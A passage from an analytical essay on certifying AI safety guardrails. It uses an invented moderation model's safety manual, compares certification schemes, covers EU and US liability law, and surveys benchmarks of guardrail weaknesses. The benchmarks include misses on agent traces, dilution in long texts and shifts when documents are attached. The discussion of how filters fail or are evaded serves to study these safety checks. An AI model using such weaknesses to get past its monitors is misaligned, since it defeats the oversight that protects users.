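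The card shows how an integrator benefits when a supplier discloses a component's weaknesses. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A platform that knows this can lower its threshold, pay for more human review or press OpenAI to fix the problem. It can't tell whether a competing product has a smaller or larger gap.

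OpenAI also checks that integrators meet certain conditions before giving them the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation must apply for access and have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST offers free software that handles both tasks, so even a small platform can qualify. The access requirement is an assumption of use, which OpenAI enforces by refusing anyone who doesn't meet it. The maker of a freely downloadable model can state the same condition but can't enforce it.

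### A safety manual for an invented model

Here is a one-page safety manual for an invented moderation model called Sieve. All the figures are made up.

**Sieve 2.1 safety manual, revision 3**

- **Function:** gives a text a score from 0 to 1 under one of four supplied policies: violence, self-harm, sexual content and help with cyberattacks.
- **Evidence:** at a threshold of 0.5, a miss rate of 6% and a false alarm rate of 2% on 20,000 forum messages written by adults.
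- **Excluded uses:** images, audio, and any policy that the integrator has rewritten but not tested.
- **Known failures:** misses more texts with deliberate misspellings, and wrongly flags more quotations from news and history than other harmless text.
- **Timing and errors:** returns either a score or "no verdict" within two seconds. "No verdict" never means "safe".
- **Problem reports:** integrators send serious misses to the supplier, which warns every registered integrator.

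The integrator must make these assumptions true:

1. The writers are adults who write in English.
2. Each text has at most 2,000 words.
3. The product has no legitimate need for content that the chosen policy covers.
4. Every text waits for its score before anybody reads it or any software acts on it, and a text with no verdict stays blocked.
5. Someone or something responds suitably to each flag, which includes offering help to a writer at risk.
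6. A careful reader could recognise the harm from the text alone.

Suppose three companies are considering buying Sieve. One makes a homework tutor for children aged 9 to 14. Another is a security firm whose assistant helps analysts study malware. The third sells a coding agent that edits files and runs commands overnight.

| Assumption | Homework tutor | Malware assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
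| 1. Adults writing in English | Fails: the writers are children | Fails for malware samples, which are code | Fails: most of the text is code and error messages |
| 2. At most 2,000 words | Holds if the app limits pasted text | Fails: samples and logs are longer | Fails: many files are longer |
| 3. No legitimate need for the content | Fails for some history lessons | Fails: attack code is the subject of the work | Mostly holds |
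| 4. Every text waits for its score | Fails: answers appear word by word | Holds | Fails: commands run without a check |
| 5. Suitable response to flags | Fails until the company adds one | Holds: an analyst reviews each flag | Fails: nobody is watching at night |
| 6. Harm is visible in the text | Holds | Fails: malware authors disguise their code | Fails: the harm depends on what a command affects |

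**The homework tutor** can probably use Sieve, with some work. The company has to test it on real children's messages, whose spelling and slang differ from those of adults on a forum, and may need to lower the threshold. It should also rewrite the violence policy to allow lessons about wars and massacres, then test the new version. To meet the fourth assumption, the tutor can hold back each answer until the score arrives, a delay of up to two seconds. Alternatively, the company could add a filter that checks text in real time while the model is still producing it, which is how Qwen (2025) presents Qwen3Guard. A self-harm flag should lead to a helpline and a responsible adult, not just a refusal.

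**The malware assistant** fails mainly on the third assumption. If analysts submit 200 samples of attack code a day and Sieve misses 6% of them, it flags the other 188. The supplier would count these as correct detections, but each one interrupts legitimate work. The firm has to switch off the cyberattack policy and control misuse another way, such as by checking who its customers are and recording what they do. It could divide long logs to satisfy the second assumption, but a 10,000-word log makes five pieces. If the false alarm rate is 2% per piece and errors are independent, Sieve would flag about one harmless log in ten. Sieve might still be useful for screening the analysts' own messages, though the firm may decide this isn't worth the effort.

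**The coding agent** should not rely on Sieve as its main protection. A command to delete a folder reads the same whether the folder contains temporary files or a customer's only backup, so no threshold can separate the two cases. The company needs to limit which files and accounts the agent can reach, run it on an isolated copy of the project, and require a person's approval for any irreversible action. It could also send every command to Sieve, but with 40 commands per task, that would add up to 80 seconds, and the sixth assumption would still fail. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar division for robots, in which one module screens the plan and another puts physical limits on each movement.

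The manual would help all three companies, even though Sieve suits only one of them reasonably well. The agent company could reject Sieve after an hour of reading instead of discovering the problem after an accident. The tutor company would get a list of tasks, some of which it might otherwise have overlooked.

Some of these assumptions are much harder to check than those in a chip manual. An engineer can count words and trace each message's path, but deciding whether a reader could recognise the harm from the text alone takes judgement, and an integrator in a hurry may decide in its own favour. The list can also go out of date. Someone writing a text filter's manual in 2020 would have had little reason to include the sixth assumption, because hardly any customers had software agents that ran commands.

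A bigger difficulty is that customers can write their own policies for many new guardrails. The 61508 Association accepts highly configurable parts, but it wants the manual to list the permitted configurations and the level each one can achieve. A supplier can list the ways to arrange a controller's modules, but not every policy a customer might write. It is probably most practical to certify a few reference policies and require integrators to test any others, as IBM already asks them to do for custom criteria. This weakens the case for certification, because the policies integrators write themselves are often the ones that matter most in their products.

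### What existing certificates and test schemes cover

The association distinguishes certificates for products from certificates for a company's safety management and for a person's competence. The same distinction helps with AI schemes, because a buyer might take any of the following as approval of a guardrail:

- **ISO/IEC 42001 (2023)** is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, within a stated scope. A well-managed company can hold it and still release a weak guardrail.
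- **AIUC-1**, a scheme that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, covers AI agents. Its certificate is about the agent that a company offers, so any guardrail inside counts only as part of that product.
- **Singapore's AI Verify (2022)** is a voluntary testing framework for AI systems, and its developers don't promise that a tested system is safe. In 2025, Singapore also ran a pilot that paired testing firms with companies using generative AI. The pilot tested deployed applications.
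- **China's TC260-003 requirements (2024)** apply to generative AI services for the public. On sampled test questions, a service must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. The object is the service, whether a refusal comes from the main model or from a filter.

China's two limits resemble a maximum miss rate and a maximum false alarm rate, which makes them the closest of these to a guardrail specification. But a service could pass because its main model is cautious, even if its filter does very little, so another company that bought only the filter would learn almost nothing from the result.

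An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is similar to one that covers only the first part of IEC 61508, which the association calls a company certificate and considers valid for that purpose. It can give a buyer some assurance that the supplier keeps records and handles complaints. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties could check AI safety cases against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, review the evidence, and check whether the controls still work. These checks would be much more useful to an integrator than the certificate alone.

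None of the four schemes certifies a particular version of a guardrail for use in other companies' products. The association's checklist for certificates suggests that such a certificate would need to state the exact version and configuration, the revision of the safety manual, any conditions on the user, and whether the certifier examined the product once or keeps checking it. A certificate for Sieve might cover version 2.1, identified by the hash of its file, with the four supplied policies at a threshold of 0.5, and only for integrators who follow revision 3 of the manual. It would not cover the tutor company's rewritten violence policy.

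## The case for putting the duty on product makers by law and contract

Besides rewriting Sieve's violence policy, the tutor company picks the threshold and decides what its app does after a flag. These choices probably affect children's safety more than a change of a point or two in the miss rate. Supporters of the fourth answer would therefore leave Sieve uncertified, hold the tutor company responsible for the whole product, and require Sieve's supplier to provide the information the company needs.

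In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For many guardrail errors, that is the product maker. Suppose the tutor company can test Sieve on its own pupils' messages for €4,000. A supplier with 300 customers would spend €1.2 million running a similar test for each, and would first have to persuade them to share private messages. The supplier can still fix faults in the model itself more cheaply than anyone else, so the argument leaves it with some responsibility.

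Liability also covers assumptions that nobody wrote down. An injured user needs to show only that the product was less safe than people had a right to expect and that this caused the injury, not which condition failed.

A court can also decide a claim before anyone has agreed on a technical standard. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed two 2025 deadlines for standards on high-risk AI. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A certification scheme that depended on the missing standards would have had to wait for them.

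### When the EU AI Act treats a guardrail as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that sells the system under its own name. A system can become high-risk by serving as a safety component. EU lawmakers redefined that term in a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Under the new Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A filter sold to catch self-harm messages probably qualifies, but one that masks phone numbers or blocks swearing probably doesn't, because it protects privacy or politeness.

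A supplier may not be able to avoid the "safety component" label by describing its product only as "content moderation", even though the provider determines the intended purpose. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, realistic failures matter as well as stated purposes. Another firm, Arthur Cox, points out that under the draft, the AI Act's definition is separate from those in other EU product laws, so a part could be a safety component under the Act but not under the law on lifts, for example.

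However, a safety component doesn't automatically make anything high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current rules. A safety component of a physical product counts only if the product falls under one of the EU laws listed in the Act and must undergo a third-party safety assessment. A separate list, Annex III, covers sensitive uses such as hiring, exams and the water supply. The rules would probably apply to some invented products as follows:

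| Product | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A talking toy with a filter against dangerous suggestions | Yes, if toy law requires a third-party assessment | The filter is a safety component of a regulated product |
| An AI agent at a waterworks, with a guardrail that blocks dangerous valve commands | Yes | Annex III covers safety components in the water supply |
| A school tutor that marks work and chooses the next lesson | Yes | Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes |
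| A homework tutor for families that only explains things | No | Neither route applies, even with a self-harm filter |

The last two rows are odd because the duties that apply depend little on how much the filter matters to the child. The school tutor is high-risk because it marks work, which has nothing to do with self-harm, and a child may be just as likely to confide in the family tutor.

When a high-risk safety component goes into a regulated product, the law often moves the responsibility to the product maker. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the manufacturer becomes the provider if it markets the AI system under its own name. The toy company would then have to manage the filter's risks, keep the technical documents and arrange the assessment. The July amendment also clarifies that a manufacturer needn't choose an outside assessor just because its product contains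 such a component, if the product law lets it rely on harmonised standards instead.

Machinery law, by contrast, will require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning from January 20, 2027, according to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026). The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, but the Commission must write matching rules into machinery law by August 2, 2028. EU lawmakers have therefore chosen component assessment for the person detector on a factory robot but not for the filter in a chatbot.

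One new rule in the AI Act makes product makers responsible for their guardrails whether or not the system is high-risk. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Systems built for that purpose are illegal regardless of safeguards. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union lists prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards, which should demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood in each specific case. The maker of an image generator therefore has to show that its filter works inside that generator, and a supplier's general test results would help but wouldn't be enough.

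### What suppliers have to tell product makers

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the AI Act's amended Article 25(4), which comes closest to requiring a safety manual for a guardrail. The provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component in it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplied items, so a company that sells only a moderation model can't easily claim that the rule doesn't cover it.

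The Article doesn't specify what the information should contain. The amended Article 25(2) is more specific, but it covers a different situation, where somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. For example, a school software company might adapt a general chatbot to mark exams. The chatbot's original provider must then hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

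Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what the written agreements could cover. A supplier might report:

- the component's average performance, and how it varies between uses and over time
- events that could make the performance worse
- how the supplier tested the component
- known vulnerabilities, and updates that fix them
- serious incidents in other products that use the same component.

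For Sieve, this would include its weaker results on misspelled messages and any dangerous miss another customer had reported. An integrator could discover the misspelling problem by testing, but it can learn about other customers' incidents only if the supplier passes them on. Schnurr also thinks suppliers should send some news unprompted, because customers can't ask about a change they haven't heard of.

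Schnurr would apply the duty only if the supplier has a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion would fail if the supplier's conduct showed that it knew of the use and had accepted it. These limits are sensible for a search engine that a hiring agent happens to consult, since the search company may never learn of the use. They seem too generous to guardrail suppliers, who sell their products to reduce risk. Schnurr also proposes that a provider may ask for more information the more a component shapes the system's risks, which should entitle providers to ask for more about guardrails than about most other components. CERRE, the think tank behind the paper, received support or input for the project from members including Microsoft, which sells guardrails, though CERRE states that these members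 bear no responsibility for the contents.

A longer supply chain makes the duty harder to enforce. If a UiPath customer builds a high-risk hiring agent that relies on Microsoft's filter, the customer has a contract with UiPath but may have none with Microsoft about that filter. Schnurr recommends that each company get the information from the one before it in the chain and pass it on. Article 25(4) mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers, so UiPath would have to secure Microsoft's help through its own contract with Microsoft.

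There is also an exception for anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source license, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian both use such a license, Apache 2.0, so a school tutor company that downloads one of them may get no agreement and no right to ask questions. The amendment added "AI model" to the main duty but not to the exception, so somebody could argue that open moderation models are no longer exempt. That reading is probably wrong, because the exception would not need to exclude general-purpose models unless models counted as components.

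General-purpose models have their own rules. Under Article 53, their providers must give integrators documents that explain the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the license
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs
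- the instructions and tools needed for integration
- the type and origin of the training data.

The list doesn't include error rates for any task. The rule also covers only models that can competently do a wide range of things, so it probably excludes a moderation model that only sorts content. A tutor company that rents a chat model and a filter from the same cloud company would be entitled to a description of the chat model but might get nothing comparable for the filter. Providers of most open-source general-purpose models don't owe integrators these documents either, but the exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

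### Who compensates an injured user

The AI Act's fines go to public authorities, so people who are hurt can instead seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

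Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product and the needs of its intended users, who may be children. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they also consider any failure to prevent it.

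That last factor could be awkward for guardrail suppliers. Sieve misses 6% of disallowed texts even under its stated conditions, so it regularly fails at its purpose. A court is unlikely to call every miss a defect, since no filter on the market is perfect. It would probably consider what the supplier promised and whether the error rate was unusually high for such a product.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product maker if the component made the product defective. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product maker's instructions. This gives suppliers a good reason to write down their assumptions of use. A supplier that had clearly limited Sieve to adult writers would be better able to blame the tutor company's design than one that had said nothing.

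If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and no contract between the companies can reduce that claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume this if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that one is likely.

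The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim for a wider range of harms, but withdrew it in 2025. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for the product.

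The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to pass the rules into national law. An older version of an app stays under the earlier rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. A directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until a country has adopted it, so an injured user in a country that misses the deadline would probably have to rely on the old national law.

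### Security checks on bought-in parts

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires makers of connected products and software to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't compromise their products' security. A maker might check whether the supplier issues regular security updates, look for the component in a database of known vulnerabilities, or test it. A maker that finds a vulnerability must tell whoever maintains the component and fix the problem in its own product.

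For a guardrail, this means checking that a downloaded model comes from the real supplier and that an attacker can't replace it or switch it off. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether the guardrail recognises teenage slang. A missed self-harm message is a safety failure but not normally a security one, though a trick that lets an attacker bypass the guardrail might count as both. The law covers online services mainly when they support an app or device, so a tutor that runs only on a website may fall outside it.

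The dates for all these rules are spread over three years:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: documents for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| AI Act: ban on systems that generate abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | December 2, 2026 |
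| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III, including suppliers' written agreements | December 2, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, including due diligence | December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act: safety components of regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

### American law and suppliers' terms

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 25(4), and injured people rely mostly on state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many state courts consult, makes a component seller liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the seller played a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. A supplier that only sells a sound part to a careless buyer is usually not liable.

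American courts haven't settled whether an AI chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead, including one against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling on how a chatbot company and its supplier should share liability.

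California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, puts some duties directly on product makers. The company that operates such a chatbot must have a procedure for preventing self-harm content and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. An injured user can sue. The duty applies regardless of how good the operator's filter is or who supplied it. The law may not cover a homework tutor, though, because it is about chatbots that meet people's social needs.

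Suppliers' standard terms put most of the risk on the integrator. Under the Apache 2.0 license, which covers both gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian, users are "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". The license also excludes warranties and most liability as far as the law allows. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models has similar wording, and also requires users to protect Meta from "any claim by any third party arising out of or related to your use". If somebody sued Meta over a user's product, Meta could ask that user to cover the cost.

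Contracts for hosted services commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. That gives small customers little protection because their fees are low, and it could give customers of a free moderation service almost none.

In line with the fourth answer, these terms make the licensee responsible for deciding whether a model is appropriate. To decide, the licensee needs to know how the model performs on different kinds of text, but neither license requires the supplier to disclose this.

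### A missed message in a tutoring app

Suppose a cloud company rents out a chat model with a moderation model switched on by default. A tutoring company uses both in a homework app for children aged 9 to 14, and starts selling it to families in the EU in March 2027. In May, a 13-year-old writes in misspelled slang that she wants to hurt herself and asks the app for help. The moderation model misses the message, the chat model gives a harmful answer, and she injures herself. Her treatment and other losses come to €80,000.

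The AI Act does little for her. The app only explains homework, so it isn't high-risk, and the cloud company didn't have to make a written agreement with the tutor company about the filter. It did have to provide the Annex XII documents about the chat model. If the tutor company had sold a version to schools for marking work, the duty to make an agreement would have begun in December 2027, too late for this accident. The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't help either, because nobody attacked the app.

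Her family would therefore rely on the Product Liability Directive, if their country had adopted it. They would probably start with the tutor company, which sold them the app. They could argue that parents have a right to expect that an app for children won't help a child hurt herself. The company might reply that the harmful answer was information, not a product, since the directive isn't meant to cover the content of things like e-books. The family would have a better case if they focused on the app's missing protection rather than the words it produced.

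They would also have to show that the answer contributed to the injury and that she wouldn't have done the same without it. This is hard to prove for self-harm. The conversation logs might settle the question, and a court could order the company to produce them.

Who finally pays depends on what went wrong. The table applies if the family proves its case, the cloud contract limits the tutor company's claims to €6,000, and that limit is enforceable under national law.

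| What went wrong | Who is probably liable to the family | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The documentation limited the filter to adults, and the tutor company used it for children anyway | Tutor company | Tutor company: €80,000 |
| The filter flagged the message, but the app ignored the flag | Tutor company | Tutor company: €80,000 |
| The cloud company promoted the filter for schools, but it misses common teenage slang | Both, each for the full amount | Tutor company: €74,000; cloud company: €6,000 |
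| The same, but the tutor company has gone bankrupt with no money or insurance | Both, but only the cloud company can pay | Cloud company: €80,000 |

In the third row, if the court considers the cloud company 70% responsible, that company's share of the loss is €56,000. But if the tutor company has paid the family, it can recover only €6,000 from the cloud company, so it bears more than nine-tenths of the loss despite being less at fault. In the fourth row, the family can claim the full loss from the cloud company because the contract doesn't bind the family.

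The directive therefore protects the injured child much better than it protects the small company that bought the filter. A company that knew this might negotiate a higher limit, though a start-up has little bargaining power against a large cloud company.

### Liability after the harm, and small companies that can't assess a filter

The most obvious objection is that compensation comes after a child is hurt. Supporters can reply that companies take care to avoid having to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains why this incentive works badly for small companies. Suppose a tutoring app has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €5,000 a year, so it would be worth spending €3,000 a year to prevent it. But a company with only €200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is €200 a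 year and it has no financial reason to spend the €3,000.

Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would bear the rest of the loss and could charge careless companies more. But to set a fair price, the insurer would need to know how often the filter misses children's messages. It would probably ask for test results or a voluntary certificate, so someone would still have to assess the component.

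Small companies also can't easily judge what they are liable for. A small homework app may need more than a year to collect a useful test set, but it can be sued in the first week. Liability gives the company a reason to test the filter, but the company still lacks messages to test it on. The directive helps little, because a court orders disclosure only after somebody has made a claim, and an integrator has no similar right to see the supplier's results before it buys.

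This objection seems right about the law as it stands, but lawmakers could meet much of it by extending the information duty. They could require any company that sells a guardrail to protect people's health to disclose the guardrail's error rates, test conditions and known failures, whether or not the buyer's product is high-risk. Schnurr warns that suppliers may stop serving high-risk customers if their duties are uncertain or excessive, which could be harmful in fields such as medicine. A short, fixed list of disclosures would be less uncertain than the open-ended duty in Article 25(4). It would also cover much of what a safety manual does. The main remaining disagreement with supporters of certification would then be whether someone independent should check the supplier's figures before anybody relies on them.

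## Whether a guardrail's test results hold in a new product

An independent check of a supplier's figures is worth paying for only if the figures help predict how the guardrail will perform in the buyer's product. Sieve's manual gives a miss rate of 6% on forum messages written by adults. If the rate on children's homework questions could be anything from 5% to 90%, the tutor company can't use the 6% figure, even if an assessor has confirmed it.

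Supporters of certifying against an assumed use can accept some variation in performance, because the manual limits the claim to stated conditions. But their approach works only if performance holds up reasonably well under those conditions and the supplier can name in advance the changes that would ruin it. Researchers have published many relevant experiments since 2025.

### Rules from eight fields

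Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including social media, finance, law and government regulation. They extracted over 1,000 rules from the documents. For each rule, a language model with few safety restrictions wrote texts that broke the rule, and a model then edited those texts slightly to produce harmless ones on the same topic. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items, about half of them harmful, and the team tested 19 guardrails on it.

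They mainly report F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flags that are correct) with recall (R, the share of harmful items that the filter flags). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.45.

| Guardrail | EU AI Act | Finance | Cybersecurity | Online communities |
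|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.478 | 0.646 | 0.880 | 0.609 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.053 | 0.585 | 0.835 | 0.659 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.679 | 0.904 | 0.850 | 0.705 |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 0.566 | 0.865 | 0.802 | 0.743 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 0.283 | 0.641 | 0.802 | 0.569 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.166 |

If half the items in a test are harmful, a filter that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. If half of the EU AI Act items are harmful too, only one of the 19 guardrails, Granite Guardian 3B, beat that score, and only slightly. Llama Guard 4 caught fewer than 4% of the violations among those items, although it is two generations newer than Llama Guard 2 and does well on cybersecurity.

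Microsoft's filter scored 0.025 on the EU AI Act items, which cover things like subliminal manipulation and biased insurance decisions. These fit none of the filter's four main categories, so the score is little evidence of how well it detects what Microsoft built it to detect. The test broke an assumption of use, and an integrator could have predicted the result by reading the list of categories.

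That explanation is probably incomplete, since Azure Content Safety also scored only 0.166 on online communities, where hate and harassment are common concerns. But categories clearly matter a lot. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 of all the guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

The harmless test items closely resemble harmful ones, which makes them unusually hard to classify, so a guardrail may raise false alarms less often in an ordinary product. But guardrails score lower when people deliberately try to evade them, so results on ordinary text overstate how well a guardrail will perform in any product where people do this.

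### From chat messages to agent actions

An integrator can tell from a guardrail's documentation which categories of harm it leaves out, but it is harder to predict how well the guardrail will handle a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar format.

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Qwen3Guard on eight standard sets of user messages and model answers, where its F1 was between 0.66 and 0.86. Its F1 fell to 0.10 on ATBench, a collection of records of AI agents using tools over many steps. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.07 on ATBench. The general-purpose model GPT-5.2 scored 0.67 on the same records, so the task wasn't impossible.

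*AgentDoG* (2026) reports the same pattern. General models did much better than existing guardrails on agent records, and Google's ShieldGemma caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe ones. The paper suggests this is because guardrail makers mostly train and test on single messages and short chats.

Even "works on agents" is too vague for a safety manual. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a version of AgentDoG was better than the model it came from at judging complete records but worse at judging single steps. The maker of the overnight coding agent needs to stop a command before it runs, so only the single-step figure would help.

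A change of subject can matter much less. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes PolicyGuard-4B, which checks whether a web agent's actions follow a written policy. The researchers trained it on four of five domains, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each domain held out in turn. F1 was about 93% on the training domains and 90.9% on the held-out ones.

However, Pham and colleagues also ran PolicyGuard-4B on the ATBench records, which have a different format and test for general safety instead of compliance with a given policy. It scored 0.07, compared with 0.88 on its own benchmark. A new subject had lowered the score by about two points, while the new format and task together lowered it by about 80. A supplier that wrote "suitable for web agents" would leave out the format and task, which affected the score most.

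### Long texts and attached documents

A guardrail may also miss harmful text because that text is a small fraction of what it reads. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. Across 15 guardrails, the share of harmful items caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the length increased. Llama Guard 4's share fell from 56% to 7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b held up best, with a fall from 84% to 69%.

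To test whether length alone lowered recall, the team replaced the harmless passages with repeated copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with the harmless passages. The main problem is therefore the dilution of harmful text by harmless text. Dilution also caused losses of 33 to 41 points across six guardrails when the filler was real chat logs, program code or Chinese text. At the greatest length, WildGuard's output was unreadable in 40% of cases, so an integrator would need a rule like Sieve's, which keeps a text blocked if there is no verdict.

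The integrator can cut a long text into pieces and flag the whole text if the guardrail flags any piece. Chen and colleagues used pieces of 64 to 512 words, chose the size according to the length of the text, and raised the average of their main scores by about 22 points. But checking more pieces causes more false alarms, as with the malware assistant's logs. Cutting a 10,000-word log into 20 pieces instead of five would raise the share of harmless logs that Sieve flags from about a tenth to a third if its errors were independent, which they probably aren't. Although the team's overall scores improved, an integrator should measure false alarms again after adding this step.

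Much shorter additions can change a verdict too. Many products search for relevant documents and attach them to the user's question before a model answers it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three Llama Guard models and two general OpenAI models as guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages attached to each. On average, the verdict on the question changed in 11% of cases, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases. When the guardrails judged answers instead of questions, 8% of verdicts changed, and Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict least often of the three Llama Guards.

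A single attached document caused most of the drop in the guardrail's performance, and adding more, up to ten, made only a modest difference. Telling the guardrail about the documents, or having it reason for longer, helped only slightly. An integrator can avoid the problem by sending the guardrail only the question, but then needs a separate check for harmful material in the documents.

More context sometimes helps. On the code and cybersecurity items in POLY-GUARD, most guardrails did better on conversations than on single messages, by more than five points of F1 on average. A conversation often shows what someone wants, which an encyclopedia article placed around a threat does not. A word limit is therefore a crude condition, though it is easy to check.

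### Languages with and without training data

The results are encouraging for languages that a supplier has trained on. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers English and ten Indian languages. Its average F1 on user messages was 0.880 across all eleven languages, compared with 0.891 for English alone. On model answers, the gap between English and the other languages was about 0.01.

An integrator can't infer from those figures how the guardrail will perform in a twelfth language. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation model for 17 languages and is unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark, treats the mix of training data as crucial to performance. On OpenAI's exam questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b at its highest reasoning setting answered 85% correctly in Spanish but only 60% in Yoruba. The test didn't involve moderation, but a model that understands Yoruba that poorly will probably also miss threats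 written in it.

The obvious way to test a guardrail in a local language is to translate an English test set. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, warns that poor translations can bias the results. If a translator turns a threat into a polite remark, a guardrail that correctly allows the remark will be scored as missing a threat. Having native speakers write the test items from scratch would reduce this risk but cost more.

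### Filters that read the buyer's own rules

A supplier might try to avoid mismatched policies by letting each customer provide its own. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* claims that the model generalises because it interprets the customer's written policy. *DynaGuard* (2025) makes a similar claim for a smaller model, which pointed out breaches of instructions it hadn't seen in training so that a chat model could correct its answers. If such claims hold, one certified filter could serve both the homework tutor and the malware assistant.

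However, the scores depend on the test. The 4-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* (2026) gave correct verdicts on 89.3% of the items in its creators' benchmark, but on only 71.8% in DynaBench, another benchmark with custom rules. A buyer who saw only the first score would expect less than half the error rate measured on DynaBench.

OpenAI's internal test gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b several policies at once, and the model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts. This scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score only 48%. The result is still a useful warning to an integrator that plans to act on several labels together.

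A guardrail may also fail to use the rules it is given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this with texts that violated a policy. They deleted only the violated rules and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should have. DynaGuard's larger model changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model with no guardrail training, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points.

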